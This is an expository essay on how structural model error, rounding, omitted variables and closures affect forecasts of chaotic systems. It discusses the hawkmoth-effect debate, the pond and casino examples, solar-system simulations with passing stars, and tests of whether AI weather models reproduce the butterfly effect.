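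Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, report that meteorologists generally accept model error as the main source of error growth in weather forecasts. Their evidence includes Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble accurately predicted landfall near New York, while the ensemble from the American weather service NCEP predicted that the storm would head out to sea. This suggests model error, but each centre also starts from its own estimate of the atmosphere's state, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the equations were responsible. A better test is to run one centre's model from the other's estimate. Such studies generally find that errors that vary from case to case come from the starting state, while persistent biases come from the equations.

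### Why the two errors are hard to separate

If a wrong equation has nearly the same effect as a wrong start, adjusting either one can make a forecast fit the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather forecasting. For 36 dates in 2017, they adjusted GraphCast to reproduce the known weather of the following ten days. Adjusting only the starting state cut the forecast error by 79%. Keeping the start fixed and slightly correcting the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, cut the error by 76%. Adjusting both cut it by 80%. The size of the improvement therefore did not show which error was responsible.

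They then checked changes to the starting state with a second neural network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. A better estimate of the real atmosphere should improve both networks' forecasts, whereas a change that only compensates for GraphCast's errors should improve only GraphCast's. So they accepted a change only if it improved both forecasts, and otherwise corrected GraphCast's weights.

| Adjustment | Error reduction in GraphCast | Error reduction in Pangu-Weather |
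|---|---|---|
| Start only, without the check | 79% | 14% |
| Start only, with the check | 31% | 21% |
| Start and weights together, with the check | 75% | not applicable |

Much of the original 79% apparently came from starting states that compensated for GraphCast's own errors. The corrected weights are not a reliable measure of those errors either, because they worked only with the adjusted starting state. With the original one, they made the day-5 forecast 9% worse. The two networks may also share errors, and a starting state that compensates for a shared error would pass the check.

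The result weakens the evidence against the two-week limit on weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* got that evidence by adjusting GraphCast's starting states in the same way. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer limit, because they cannot tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting to one stretch of weather begins.

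### Rounding and shadowing

Rounding also adds an error at each step, in about the sixteenth digit on an ordinary computer. Boffetta and colleagues solved Lorenz's equations with different time steps and found that the resulting errors grew at the usual rate, with an exponent of about 0.9. In Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?*, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic could follow the intended trajectory of Lorenz's equations only to about time 35. Reaching time 60 required an accuracy of about 10⁻³² per step.

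Yet people routinely run these equations for much longer and trust the two-winged picture that results. They justify this by shadowing, which means that a computed trajectory can stay close to a true one that starts from a slightly different state.

A system that doubles distances at every step magnifies errors forward in time, but followed backward it halves them, like a system with Λ = ½. Suppose rounding adds an error of at most ε per step, and a true trajectory ends exactly where the computed one ends. Each backward step halves the distance between the two, and the rounding error adds at most ε/2. They are therefore at most ε/2 apart one step before the end, 3ε/4 two steps before, and 7ε/8 three steps before, so the true trajectory stays within ε of the computed one all the way back to its start.

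A forecast made with slightly wrong equations can also have a shadow, meaning a true trajectory that stays close to it for a time. The logistic-map forecast with the multiplier 3.999996 starts at 0.3, and for its first 20 steps it stays within 0.000004 of a true trajectory that starts near 0.29999885.

Most chaotic systems with several variables stretch errors in some directions and shrink them in others. The shadowing theorem, which goes back to the mathematicians Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen, combines the backward argument for the stretching directions with a forward argument for the shrinking ones. It applies to hyperbolic systems, in which the directions at every state on the attractor, apart from the direction of motion, divide into stretching and shrinking ones. The rates must stay above a fixed minimum, and the two sets of directions must never come close to lining up. If the one-step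 errors are small enough, every computed trajectory near the attractor stays close to a true trajectory for all time.

Many systems do not meet these conditions. The number of stretching directions can change from one part of an attractor to another, so neither the forward nor the backward argument works throughout. The logistic map fails at 0.5, where its graph is flat and a small error disappears instead of growing. A true trajectory that reaches 0.500001 jumps almost to 1, then falls to about 10⁻¹¹ and takes 17 steps to climb back above 0.1. The forecast uses the multiplier 3.999996, so no step can take it above 0.999999. It therefore falls no lower than about 0.000004 after coming near 1, and climbs back above 0.1 in 8 steps. No starting state can make the forecast follow the true trajectory here. A typical trajectory comes within 0.00025 of 0.5, close enough to cause this failure, about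 once in 3,000 steps, so shadowing can hold for a long time before it fails.

Where shadowing holds, the computed picture of the attractor is reliable because every point in it lies close to a true state. Averages along the computed trajectory are also close to those along the true trajectory that shadows it. They match the system's long-run statistics only if that true trajectory is typical, and it may not be. For example, a trajectory computed with too few digits soon repeats itself, and the true trajectory that shadows it may be one of the rare repeating ones.

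Errors in the equations can also change a system's statistics. Boffetta and colleagues expect that small changes to most chaotic systems will have little effect on their statistics, but they give an exception. The rule that multiplies x by 4 and keeps only the fractional part produces chaos over the whole interval from 0 to 1. When they alter the rule only for x between 5/8 and 17/24, almost every trajectory settles at 2/3.

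Shadowing doesn't make the forecast accurate, because the shadow starts from a state that the real system was not in. The blog Stochastic Lifestyle cites a study in which researchers trained neural networks to satisfy the equations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The networks produced motions that obeyed the equations but started from slightly wrong positions, and they diverged widely from the motion the researchers wanted.

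## Whether probability forecasts survive a small model error

A forecaster who doesn't know the exact starting state of a chaotic system can run an ensemble and forecast probabilities instead of a single outcome. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that she has no comparable remedy for wrong equations. They claim that if the form of her equations is even slightly wrong, her probabilities can be badly misleading. This matters outside philosophy because insurers and governments act on probabilities from forecast models known to be imperfect.

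### The two apprentices

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, now known as Laplace's demon, that can calculate the future because it knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true rules but cannot measure the starting state exactly. The Freshman has the same imperfect measurements, and his rules are slightly wrong. Both forecast the density of fish in a pond from week to week, as a fraction x of the most the pond can hold.

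The Freshman uses the logistic map, x → 4x(1−x). The true rule gives that map a weight of 0.9 and adds a small quartic term:

x → 0.9 × 4x(1−x) + 0.1 × (16/5)(x − 2x³ + x⁴).

The two rules give nearly the same result over one week. If y is the Freshman's prediction for next week, the true value simplifies to y − 0.02y(1−y), so his one-step error is never more than 0.005, which it reaches when y is ½. The error is structural because no change to the multiplier in the logistic map would remove it.

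The Freshman assumes that a nearly true model gives nearly true probabilities, however far ahead he forecasts. Frigg and colleagues call this assumption the closeness-to-goodness link. To test it, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins, picked a random true starting state, and ran 1,024 ensemble members consistent with that state under both rules. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well at steps 2 and 4 but hardly at all at step 8. The Senior's ensemble still surrounded the true state, while the Freshman's gave high probability to densities that did not occur.

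They repeated the test from 2,048 random starts and measured the disagreement by relative entropy, the sum over all bins of p ln(p/q), where p is the Freshman's probability for a bin and q is the Senior's. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and in this experiment it could not exceed about 10.4. At step 8 the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, meaning the forecasts had almost nothing in common.

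Erica Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect. She chose the hawkmoth because it is better camouflaged and less photogenic than the butterfly. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, define it as sensitivity to the mathematical structure of a model. Frigg and colleagues consider it more serious than the butterfly effect.

### Why the forecasts separate

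A smaller version of the experiment shows what the result depends on. In this version, both apprentices know that the starting density is within 0.0001 of 0.3. The table gives the range of each ensemble.

| Step | Freshman's ensemble | Senior's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5372–0.5380 | 0.5395–0.5404 |
| 4 | 0.0220–0.0230 | 0.0248–0.0259 |
| 8 | 0.420–0.475 | 0.319–0.372 |

The two ensembles' ranges do not overlap at any of these steps. At steps 2 and 4 the forecasts seem to agree only because both ensembles fall in the same bin, which is about 0.03 wide. By step 8 the ensembles share no bins.

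Chaos widens the gap between the two forecasts at about the same rate as it widens each ensemble, so after the first few steps the ratio of the gap to the width stays roughly constant until the ensembles have spread over the whole range. The ensembles separate if the starting uncertainty is much smaller than the one-step error, and overlap throughout if it is much larger. When the apprentices know the start only to within 0.01, for example, both ensembles cover the whole interval by step 8, and neither forecast is much use. Frigg and colleagues distinguish a forecast that is uninformative in this way from one that is misleading.

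Misleading probabilities therefore arise when the forecaster measures the start much more accurately than her equations predict the next step. Such accurate measurements also make the model error detectable. After a few weeks the Freshman would notice that his one-week forecasts were missing the actual density by up to 0.005, fifty times his measurement error. He could then allow for this error by shifting every ensemble member by a random amount of up to 0.005 at each step. Starting from 0.3, the ensemble would still occupy only a few bins at step 4 but would cover most of the range by step 8. This forecast would be less precise than the Senior's but would no longer rule out the actual density.

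Frigg and colleagues reject a more ambitious version of this remedy, in which the forecaster averages over all possible models, weighted by how likely each is to be true. They point out that nobody can list all possible models or say how to distribute probability among them, and that the true model may not be on any list. The Freshman's correction avoids these difficulties because it needs only the typical size of his past forecast errors. But it assumes that future errors will be similar. That is reasonable in the pond, where the population keeps returning to densities he has seen before, but less so for a climate warmer than any on record.

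### The Pond Casino

Frigg and colleagues also argue that small errors in probabilities can be ruinous. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on which bin the fish density will fall in four weeks later. He pays odds equal to one divided by the probability he assigns to the event, so a winning £1 bet on an event he gives a 10% chance pays £10. Nine gamblers, who know no more about the pond than the casino does, arrive with £1,000 each. In every round, each gambler bets a tenth of his wealth on events in one band of probability, such as those between 1/16 and 1/8.

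After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had increased their wealth at least tenfold, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 starts. The casino failed within a few rounds in most runs and never lasted beyond round 40.

The Freshman's largest losses came from events that he thought very unlikely but were in fact likely. A £100 bet on a bin that contains only one of his 1,024 ensemble members pays £102,400, so a few of the bettors' wins on such bins are enough to ruin him. The casino's rapid failure is good evidence against taking very small model probabilities literally, but weaker evidence against the rest of the forecast, because the Freshman would have lost far less if he had capped the odds he offered.

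When Frigg and colleagues had the Freshman price every event as if its probability were at least 0.05, only two gamblers still made money. With a minimum of 0.1, one did, and with 0.2 none did. They suggest that someone who knows her model is imperfect should hold beliefs of this kind, in which the numbers for an event and its opposite can add up to more than one. But a casino with a minimum of 0.2 is safe from ruin mainly because it offers such poor odds. A gambler who bets £1 on each of the 32 bins pays £32 and gets back at most £5. The minimum also discards most of the forecast's information about which bins are likely.

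### What structural stability guarantees

Frigg and colleagues appeal to the mathematics of structural stability to show that the pond is not a special case. The Soviet mathematicians Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced the idea in 1937. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its rules leaves the pattern of its trajectories intact. More exactly, for any tolerance, however small, every small enough change must give a system whose trajectories can be matched with the original ones so that matched states are no further apart than the tolerance. A change counts as small only if both its values and its slopes are small.

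Modern definitions drop the tolerance and keep the matching. If f is the original rule and g the altered one, there must be a continuous, reversible matching h with

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)),

so that matched states have matched successors.

Most continuous-time systems with two variables are structurally stable, but none of them can be chaotic. In 1966 the American mathematician Stephen Smale showed that, with more variables, some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Later work established that a structurally stable system must be hyperbolic, a condition much like the one the shadowing theorem requires. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should assume her model lacks structural stability until someone shows otherwise. They admit they have no rigorous proof that probabilities must diverge without it.

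Nabergall and colleagues reply that structural stability is a very strong guarantee, and that its absence means little. A system lacks it if every neighbourhood of its rule, however small, contains even one rule whose trajectories cannot be matched with the original ones. That rule might still give almost the same forecasts over any period of practical interest. Their example is the solar system, which is structurally unstable but which astronomers predict very well. They add that the standard definition covers only rules that can be run backwards, so it does not apply to the logistic map. The map cannot be run backwards because both 0.3 and 0.7 lead to 0.84.

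Their objection goes further, because structural stability would not have helped the Freshman. If we widen the definition to include rules that cannot be run backwards, the trajectories of his rule and the true one match one to one. Both rules stretch each half of the interval over the whole of it, so every sequence of visits to the left and right halves occurs under both, and we can match the states that produce the same sequence. For example, the density that stays the same every week is 0.75 under the logistic map and about 0.7488 under the true rule. Matched states stay within about 0.005 of each other. But the Freshman starts from the density he measured, not from its match, and that small difference grows like any other error in the starting state.

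The property that Frigg and colleagues ask forecasters to prove is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast. The solar system lacks it and is still predictable, and two rules with perfectly matched trajectories can still give incompatible probabilities at step 8.

### Whether the example is typical

Nabergall and colleagues also object to the choice of the quartic term. They prove that mixing any bounded rule into another with a small enough weight can keep the maximum one-step error as low as desired. With so many nearby rules, some are bound to behave very differently. They also prove that a polynomial with large coefficients can stay close to zero between 0 and 1, and they regard the pond's quartic term as a large change that only looks small. In their view, we can learn nothing from such a contrived example about the errors that scientists actually make.

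The quartic term is less contrived than Nabergall and colleagues suggest. The true rule simplifies to y − 0.02y(1−y), where y = 4x(1−x) is the logistic map. The slopes of the two rules are therefore also close, differing by at most 0.08, while the logistic map's own slope is as steep as 4. (Nabergall and colleagues made an algebra error and placed the largest gap between the rules at x = 0.5, where they agree exactly.) A more ordinary mistake has much the same effect. Suppose the true multiplier is 3.98 and the Freshman uses 4. His one-step error is again at most 0.005, and from a start of 0.3 he predicts 0.448 at step 8 when the true value is 0.289. For forecasts over a few steps, the size of the one-step error and the rate of stretching matter much more than the form of the error.

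The one-step error is a distance between states, and the error recursion in the previous section shows how it grows. This also answers another objection from Nabergall and colleagues, who argue that the hawkmoth effect has no counterpart to exponential error growth because the distance between two models and the distance between two states are different kinds of quantity.

In *Structural Chaos*, Mayo-Wilson (2015) tries to give the precise definition that Frigg and colleagues lack. He calls a system chaotic if it can carry states from any region, however small, into any other region at every sufficiently late time. By analogy, he calls a set of models structurally chaotic at a given model if models in the set that are arbitrarily close to it can carry the same starting state into any region at every sufficiently late time. He measures the distance between two models by the maximum one-step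 error between them.

He proves that if every state has others arbitrarily close to it, the set of all possible rules is structurally chaotic at any continuous, chaotic rule. Few people would take every possible rule seriously, so he also proves a stronger version. Suppose a scientist's own rule is continuous and chaotic, and she refuses to exclude any rule that agrees with hers on all past data and differs from it at only finitely many other states, always by too little for her instruments to detect. Her set of plausible models is then structurally chaotic too.

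The logistic map, which sends 0.3 to 0.84, shows why such a result is plausible. We can change the map only at 0.3, so that it sends 0.3 to a value within 0.000003 of 0.84. By choosing that value carefully, we can put the trajectory anywhere we like at step 20, and no feasible measurement would reveal the change. However, the new rule moves the state slightly at the first step and then follows the original map, so it works exactly like a small error in the starting state.

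The theorems are therefore sound but establish less than Frigg and colleagues need. They show that for any chosen outcome, some nearby rule leads to it, but not how likely such a rule is. They also rely on rules that jump at isolated states, which few scientists would consider for a fish population. Mayo-Wilson notes that his set includes discontinuous rules and that his definition does not involve probability. He also calls the result an instance of the problem of induction, since many rules can fit everything observed so far and still give different predictions.

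### Bad forecasts without chaos

Wrong equations can make a probability forecast misleading even in a system that is not chaotic. Suppose the true multiplier in the pond is 2, so the density settles at 0.5, but the forecaster uses 2.5. Every member of her ensemble converges to 0.6, and she becomes certain of the wrong value. Her forecast is as misleading as the Freshman's and never recovers, even though no error has grown exponentially.

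Chaos alone does not make a forecast bad, either. The forecaster in the previous section whose multiplier was 3.999996 instead of 4 could still predict ten steps ahead with very little error. To judge a forecast, we need to know how large its error will be at the time that matters and how large an error its user can tolerate. We can't learn either from a proof that the system is chaotic or lacks structural stability.

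### Long-run statistics

The Freshman's forecasts improve if he looks further ahead. When Frigg and colleagues continued their experiment to steps 16 and 32, the two sets of probabilities became similar again, because both ensembles were spreading out toward the long-run statistics of their rules, which are nearly the same. The average density is 0.5 under the logistic map and about 0.4975 under the true rule. The density is below 0.25 in 33.3% of weeks under the logistic map and in about 33.6% under the true rule. A forecaster with the wrong rule can therefore predict how often the population will be low over the next thousand weeks, even though he cannot predict its level in eight weeks.

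Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this in general, and the logistic map shows why. With a multiplier of 3.82, its values vary irregularly, but at 3.83 almost every trajectory settles into a cycle of three values, close to 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier can completely change the long-run statistics.

Nabergall and colleagues' strongest point is that Smale's result doesn't establish how often this happens, because it concerns which systems lie arbitrarily close to which others, not how probable they are. Fractions, for example, lie arbitrarily close to every number on the number line, but a number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction. Similarly, some multipliers arbitrarily close to 4 make almost every trajectory settle into a cycle, yet mathematicians have proved that a multiplier picked at random very near 4 is almost certain to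 give chaos. "Picked at random" has an obvious meaning for a single multiplier but not for the set of all possible equations, so nobody can say in general whether most small model errors are harmless or ruinous.

### Climate projections

The dispute matters most for climate. Because the climate is changing, it lacks the fixed long-run statistics that the pond has, and a projection for 2080 describes conditions that nobody has observed. Frigg and colleagues criticise UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included details such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They object to precise probabilities for particular places and days. They accept that human activity is warming the climate, a conclusion that basic physics and observations both support.

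Nabergall and colleagues reply that, in climate modellers' long experience, most small changes to a model, such as retuning parameters, have little effect on the simulated climate. But some models predict a massive collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as the world warms, while others with similar descriptions of ocean mixing do not. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists must examine the evidence case by case. This is a sensible rule, but the evidence can mislead, because altered versions of one model can agree when they share an error that none of the alterations affects.

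In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) treat the case against climate projections as an argument by analogy and question whether a climate model is enough like the pond. *Climate modelling and structural stability* gives the worry more weight, suggesting that sensitivity to small structural errors may in some cases impose limits on climate modelling that faster computers and more detailed models would not easily overcome.

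In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg (a co-author of Nabergall) and his colleagues all fail. They now claim that structural model error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model's dynamics are structurally unstable. This is narrower than the central claim Frigg and colleagues made in 2014, which covered any nonlinear model with even the slightest structural error. But it still relies on structural stability, which would not have made the Freshman's forecasts reliable.

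The 2014 paper put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a nonlinear model to make predictions. For short forecasts from a measured starting state, forecasters can meet it without a theorem by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened and checking that events given a 30% chance occurred about 30% of the time. Nobody can do this for the climate of 2080, so confidence in probabilities for that climate has to come from the physics behind them and from how well the same models reproduce past climates. Both support broad claims about warming better than they support a predicted temperature for one day in London.

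## What happens when a forecast model leaves out components

Every forecast model leaves something out. Weather models omit individual raindrops, and most simulations of the planets omit the other stars. A component's size does not measure its influence on the others, so a model that keeps the large components and drops the small ones may still omit something that affects the forecast.

### A small variable that reverses the forecast

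Consider a system of two variables that change at the rates

x′ = 0.1x + y

y′ = −2x − 10y.

The second equation rapidly pulls y toward a value near −0.2x. After a few tenths of a time unit, y stays near that value as x and y shrink together at a rate of about 0.10. This joint motion is the system's slow mode, in which y accounts for only about 4% of the variance, measured as y² / (x² + y²).

A forecaster who drops y, the smaller variable, is left with x′ = 0.1x. Her forecast grows at a rate of 0.10, while the real x decays at almost exactly that rate. In the table, the full system starts on its slow mode with x = 1.

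| Time | Full system | y deleted | y replaced by −0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 7.39 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 20.1 | 0.050 |

Although y is small, it contributes about −0.2x to the rate at which x changes, twice the size of the 0.1x term, which has the opposite sign. A large variable can also be irrelevant to the forecast of x. If the equations were x′ = −0.1x and y′ = 100x − 10y, y would settle at about ten times x and account for 99% of the variance, but deleting it would not affect the forecast of x, because y does not appear in the equation for x.

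This system is linear and not chaotic, so the forecast fails because its rule is wrong, not because of sensitive dependence. In a chaotic system, an omission also adds a small error at every step, which the system amplifies like any other model error.

### What a dropped variable leaves behind

We can remove y without losing any accuracy if we solve its equation first. The solution depends on where y started and on everything x has done since:

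y(t) = e^(−10t) y(0) − 2∫₀ᵗ e^(−10(t−s)) x(s) ds.

Substituting this into the equation for x and integrating by parts gives

x′(t) = −0.1x(t) + 0.2∫₀ᵗ e^(−10(t−s)) x′(s) ds + e^(−10t)[y(0) + 0.2x(0)].

The first term is a corrected rule for x alone, and it has the right sign. The integral is a memory term that depends on how x was changing in the recent past. The weight on those changes falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every tenth of a time unit further back, so the integral is a small correction here.

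The last term depends on how far the unobserved variable y started from −0.2x. It soon vanishes, but by then it has shifted x by about a tenth of that distance. The shift decays along with x here, but it would grow in a chaotic system. Two systems with the same x can therefore have different futures, and a forecaster who could observe only x would have no way of knowing about the shift.

The physicists Robert Zwanzig and Hazime Mori developed the general form of this calculation in the 1960s. In the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, the variables X that the forecaster keeps obey an exact equation of the form

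dX/dt = R(X(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(X(t−s), s) ds + F(t),

even if the original system is nonlinear. R is the rule that depends on the present, K gives the weight of the past, and F is the effect of the unseen start, which modellers often treat as random noise. The equation does not make the problem easier, because finding K and F exactly is usually as hard as solving the full system. It is useful because it identifies what an approximation neglects. Simply deleting a variable amounts to ignoring the memory and the noise, and often to using the wrong R as well.

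### Small components in real fluids

Engineers often simplify a fluid simulation by keeping only the patterns of motion that hold the most kinetic energy. The patterns they drop are mostly small eddies, which hold little energy but turn much of the flow's motion into heat. Without these eddies or a substitute for them, energy can build up in the remaining patterns, and the simulation can settle into the wrong flow or produce values that grow without limit.

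Viscosity is negligible in most of the air around an aircraft. Yet Nabergall and colleagues point out that aeroplanes could not fly without it, because it lets the wing set up a circulation of air around itself. Palmer describes this as another singular limit. A wing generates lift however small the viscosity is, but in idealised flow with no viscosity, lift is zero.

Leaving out components can also create chaos. Lorenz's three convection equations are chaotic, but in a calculation by Curry, cited in Caltech's account, the chaos disappears from two-dimensional convection once enough of the missing terms are restored. Chaos in a simplified forecast model therefore doesn't prove that the target system is chaotic.

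### Fixed and random closures

A closure is a rule that stands in for the effect of the missing components. Replacing y with −0.2x is a deterministic closure, and the table above shows that it works well, because y follows x closely. If the missing component is itself chaotic, the remaining variables do not determine its value.

Suppose that a total S starts at zero and increases at each step by 0.001 times the current value of the logistic map, which the forecaster cannot see. If she ignores the map, she predicts that S will stay at zero. If she replaces the map's value with its long-run average of 0.5, she predicts that S will reach 5 after 10,000 steps, which is nearly right. The map's values have a standard deviation of 0.354 and are uncorrelated from one step to the next, so their deviations from the average add up like a random walk. The true total typically differs from 5 by about

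0.001 × 0.354 × √10,000 = 0.035.

An ensemble that uses the average has no spread, because every member reaches exactly 5. A random closure corrects this. If each member uses either 0.5 + 0.354 or 0.5 − 0.354 at every step, chosen by a coin toss, the ensemble spreads by the right amount, 0.035. The forecaster still cannot predict the exact total, but now knows how uncertain it is.

Researchers often test closures on a system that Lorenz introduced in 1996. In its usual form, it has eight large, slow variables X arranged in a ring, each coupled to 32 small, fast variables Y. Each slow variable obeys

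dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (the sum of its 32 Ys).

To build a deterministic closure, a researcher runs the full system, plots the sum of the Ys against X, and fits a curve. The forecast model then uses the curve in place of the 256 fast variables. The points scatter around the curve because the same X can occur with many different sets of Ys. A random closure adds noise to reproduce this scatter. Preferably, the noise persists from one step to the next, as the real deviations do.

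Palmer argues that no deterministic formula, or closure, can consistently represent the processes that a weather model cannot resolve. If errors too small for the grid affect the large-scale weather within a limited time, then two atmospheres that look identical on the grid can develop differently. A weather forecasting model first used a random closure in 1999, and most such models now use one. Many climate models still use deterministic closures, which Palmer says contributes to their systematic errors. Surprisingly, adding noise to Lorenz's 1963 equations can make the trajectory stay longer on each wing of the attractor, because it switches wings in small regions that a little noise can make it miss.

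A neural network can learn a closure without being given its formula. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on the 1996 system, some on all 264 variables and others on only the eight slow ones, with time steps of different lengths. The network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step made errors in the slow variables about seven times as large as the network trained on only the slow variables at the longest time step.

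The network with less information did better because it learned the average effect of the fast variables without reproducing their rapid error growth. The network with full information amplified its own small errors about as fast as the real system would have. Part of the difference may come from the shorter time step, which gives a network more chances to make errors, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a consistent trend as they added variables and shortened the step.

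The network that saw only the slow variables at the longest step made better forecasts, but tiny errors in those variables grew in it at about an eighth of the true rate. Someone who studied this network instead of the system would conclude that the system was much more predictable than it is.

### Stars left out of solar-system simulations

Astronomers who simulate the distant future of the planets usually treat the solar system as isolated, which seems reasonable because a typical passing star has almost no effect on the planets. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) tested this assumption with 1,000 simulations of the next 5 billion years, each with its own realistic sequence of passing stars. In 1,000 control simulations, they reduced the masses of the same stars by a factor of 1,000. The planets' starting positions varied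 by no more than 2 centimetres.

Jupiter's elliptical orbit slowly turns around the Sun. The main frequency of this turning varied about 1,000 times as much among the runs with stars as among the controls. Earlier studies had found Pluto completely stable over this period, but Pluto was lost in 39 of the 1,000 runs with stars.

The strength of an encounter depends on how differently the star pulls on the Sun and on the planets. Kaib and Raymond measure it by

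2GM/(vb²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass, v its speed, and b the distance by which it would miss the Sun if it travelled in a straight line. In the runs that lost Pluto, the strongest encounter typically measured about 0.7 metres per second for each astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Pluto is about 40 units out, so the star changed its velocity relative to the Sun by roughly 30 metres per second, less than 1% of its orbital speed. That can be enough to disrupt the pattern in which Pluto completes two orbits for every three of Neptune's, which keeps the two from meeting.

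Five of the runs with stars lost at least one planet, compared with one of the controls. These numbers are too small to give a reliable ratio, and Kaib and Raymond note that their method may underestimate how often Mercury's orbit becomes unstable. But four of those five runs with stars included an encounter among the strongest 4%, which would be very unlikely by chance. Mercury's odds of instability are about 1% in simulations of an isolated solar system, and Kaib and Raymond estimate that passing stars raise those odds by 50–80%.

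A simulation without passing stars describes the typical future of Saturn and Neptune well, because in most runs no star came close enough to have much effect on them. But it estimates the probability of losing Pluto poorly, because that depends almost entirely on rare close encounters with stars.

### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

AI weather models are neural networks trained on records of past weather to predict a later gridded state of the atmosphere from an earlier one, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. The networks have little chance to learn physical processes that these records don't capture, even though their designers don't decide which processes to leave out. Selz and Craig had found that tiny errors grow rapidly in ICON, a conventional weather model, and they tested whether AI models reproduce this growth.

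They ran the same kind of test on six AI weather models, again with starting differences of 0.1% of the present uncertainty. They ran some of these neural networks on both graphics processors (GPUs), their usual hardware, and ordinary processors (CPUs).

| AI weather model | Design | Growth of tiny errors on GPUs | Growth on CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | Slow | Slow |
| Aurora | Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters | Slow | Not run |
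| FourCastNet | Transformer that works with wave patterns | Slightly fast at first | Slow |
| NeuralGCM | Fluid equations plus a neural network | Fast at first | Slow |
| GraphCast | Graph neural network | Fastest at first | Fast at first, but weaker |
| GenCast | Generates forecasts by removing noise | Slightly fast at first | Not run |

Selz and Craig looked for six signs of the butterfly effect and found all of them in ICON. Tiny errors should grow very fast at first, where rain is falling, and at the smallest scales. They should form a different pattern from the larger errors in ordinary forecasts. Their growth should come mainly from air spreading out, as it does from the tops of storm clouds, rather than from rotating winds. Finally, a better starting state should extend how far ahead we can forecast only up to a limit.

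The experiments fell into two groups. Pangu-Weather, Aurora, and the CPU versions of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM formed the first group, which showed none of the six signs. Tiny errors either grew as fast as large ones from the beginning or shrank slightly at first. Every tenfold improvement in the starting state extended the forecast by about the same amount, down to 0.1% of the present uncertainty. If the atmosphere behaved like this, there would be no limit to how far ahead we could forecast.

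The second group consisted of GraphCast on both CPUs and GPUs, and FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast on GPUs. In this group, tiny errors did grow faster at first, and the prediction horizon showed some sign of levelling off. This was clearest in GraphCast, at about 15 days on GPUs and 17 on CPUs, and in NeuralGCM, at about 17 days. Selz and Craig traced this behaviour, which resembles the butterfly effect, to numerical noise. The errors were spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain, and at small scales they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the physically realistic level.

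The comparison between processors supports this explanation, because a real atmospheric process would not depend on the choice of processor. These networks calculate with reduced precision on GPUs, and the resulting rounding errors can be larger than the small differences being tested. GPUs can also give slightly different results when the same calculation is repeated. On CPUs, the fast growth disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's error fell by a factor of about five.

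Selz and Craig think the networks miss the butterfly effect because of their training data. The networks learn from analyses, which are estimates of the atmosphere's state. The errors in those estimates are about a thousand times as large as the differences in the experiment, so the data contain almost no information about the effects of such small differences. Most of the networks are also trained to minimise their average error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. That average barely changes when the starting state changes slightly.

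The networks' size and design made little difference. Even NeuralGCM, which solves the fluid equations for large-scale motion, did not reproduce the rapid error growth. The smoothness of the networks' forecasts alone does not explain this, because an ICON simulation with an 80-kilometre grid was about as smooth as most of them and its errors still grew rapidly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but they point to missing fast components rather than analysis errors. They trained networks on output from the 1996 Lorenz system and a simplified climate model, neither of which contains weather analysis errors. Networks trained on coarse versions of this output still missed the butterfly effect, but those trained on all the variables of the Lorenz system showed rapid error growth, even though they also minimised an average error. Missing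 fast components are therefore enough to remove the effect, although analysis errors may also contribute in networks trained on real weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested the four versions of Pangu-Weather, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the 1-hour version, tiny errors grew almost as they do in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This evidence is weaker than that from the Lorenz experiments because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version and so has more chances to add errors. It can also behave unphysically near the poles, and its fastest error growth does not always occur where it rains. The researchers do not claim that it reproduces the real butterfly effect.

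Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the previous day's weather from today's. When they applied it repeatedly, its predictions remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network predicting forwards. Physical equations fail quickly when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase small differences over time, and reversing these processes amplifies every error. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, for example, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the network succeeds because its coarse training data leave out most of the fast, strongly damped motions that make the real atmosphere hard to reverse.

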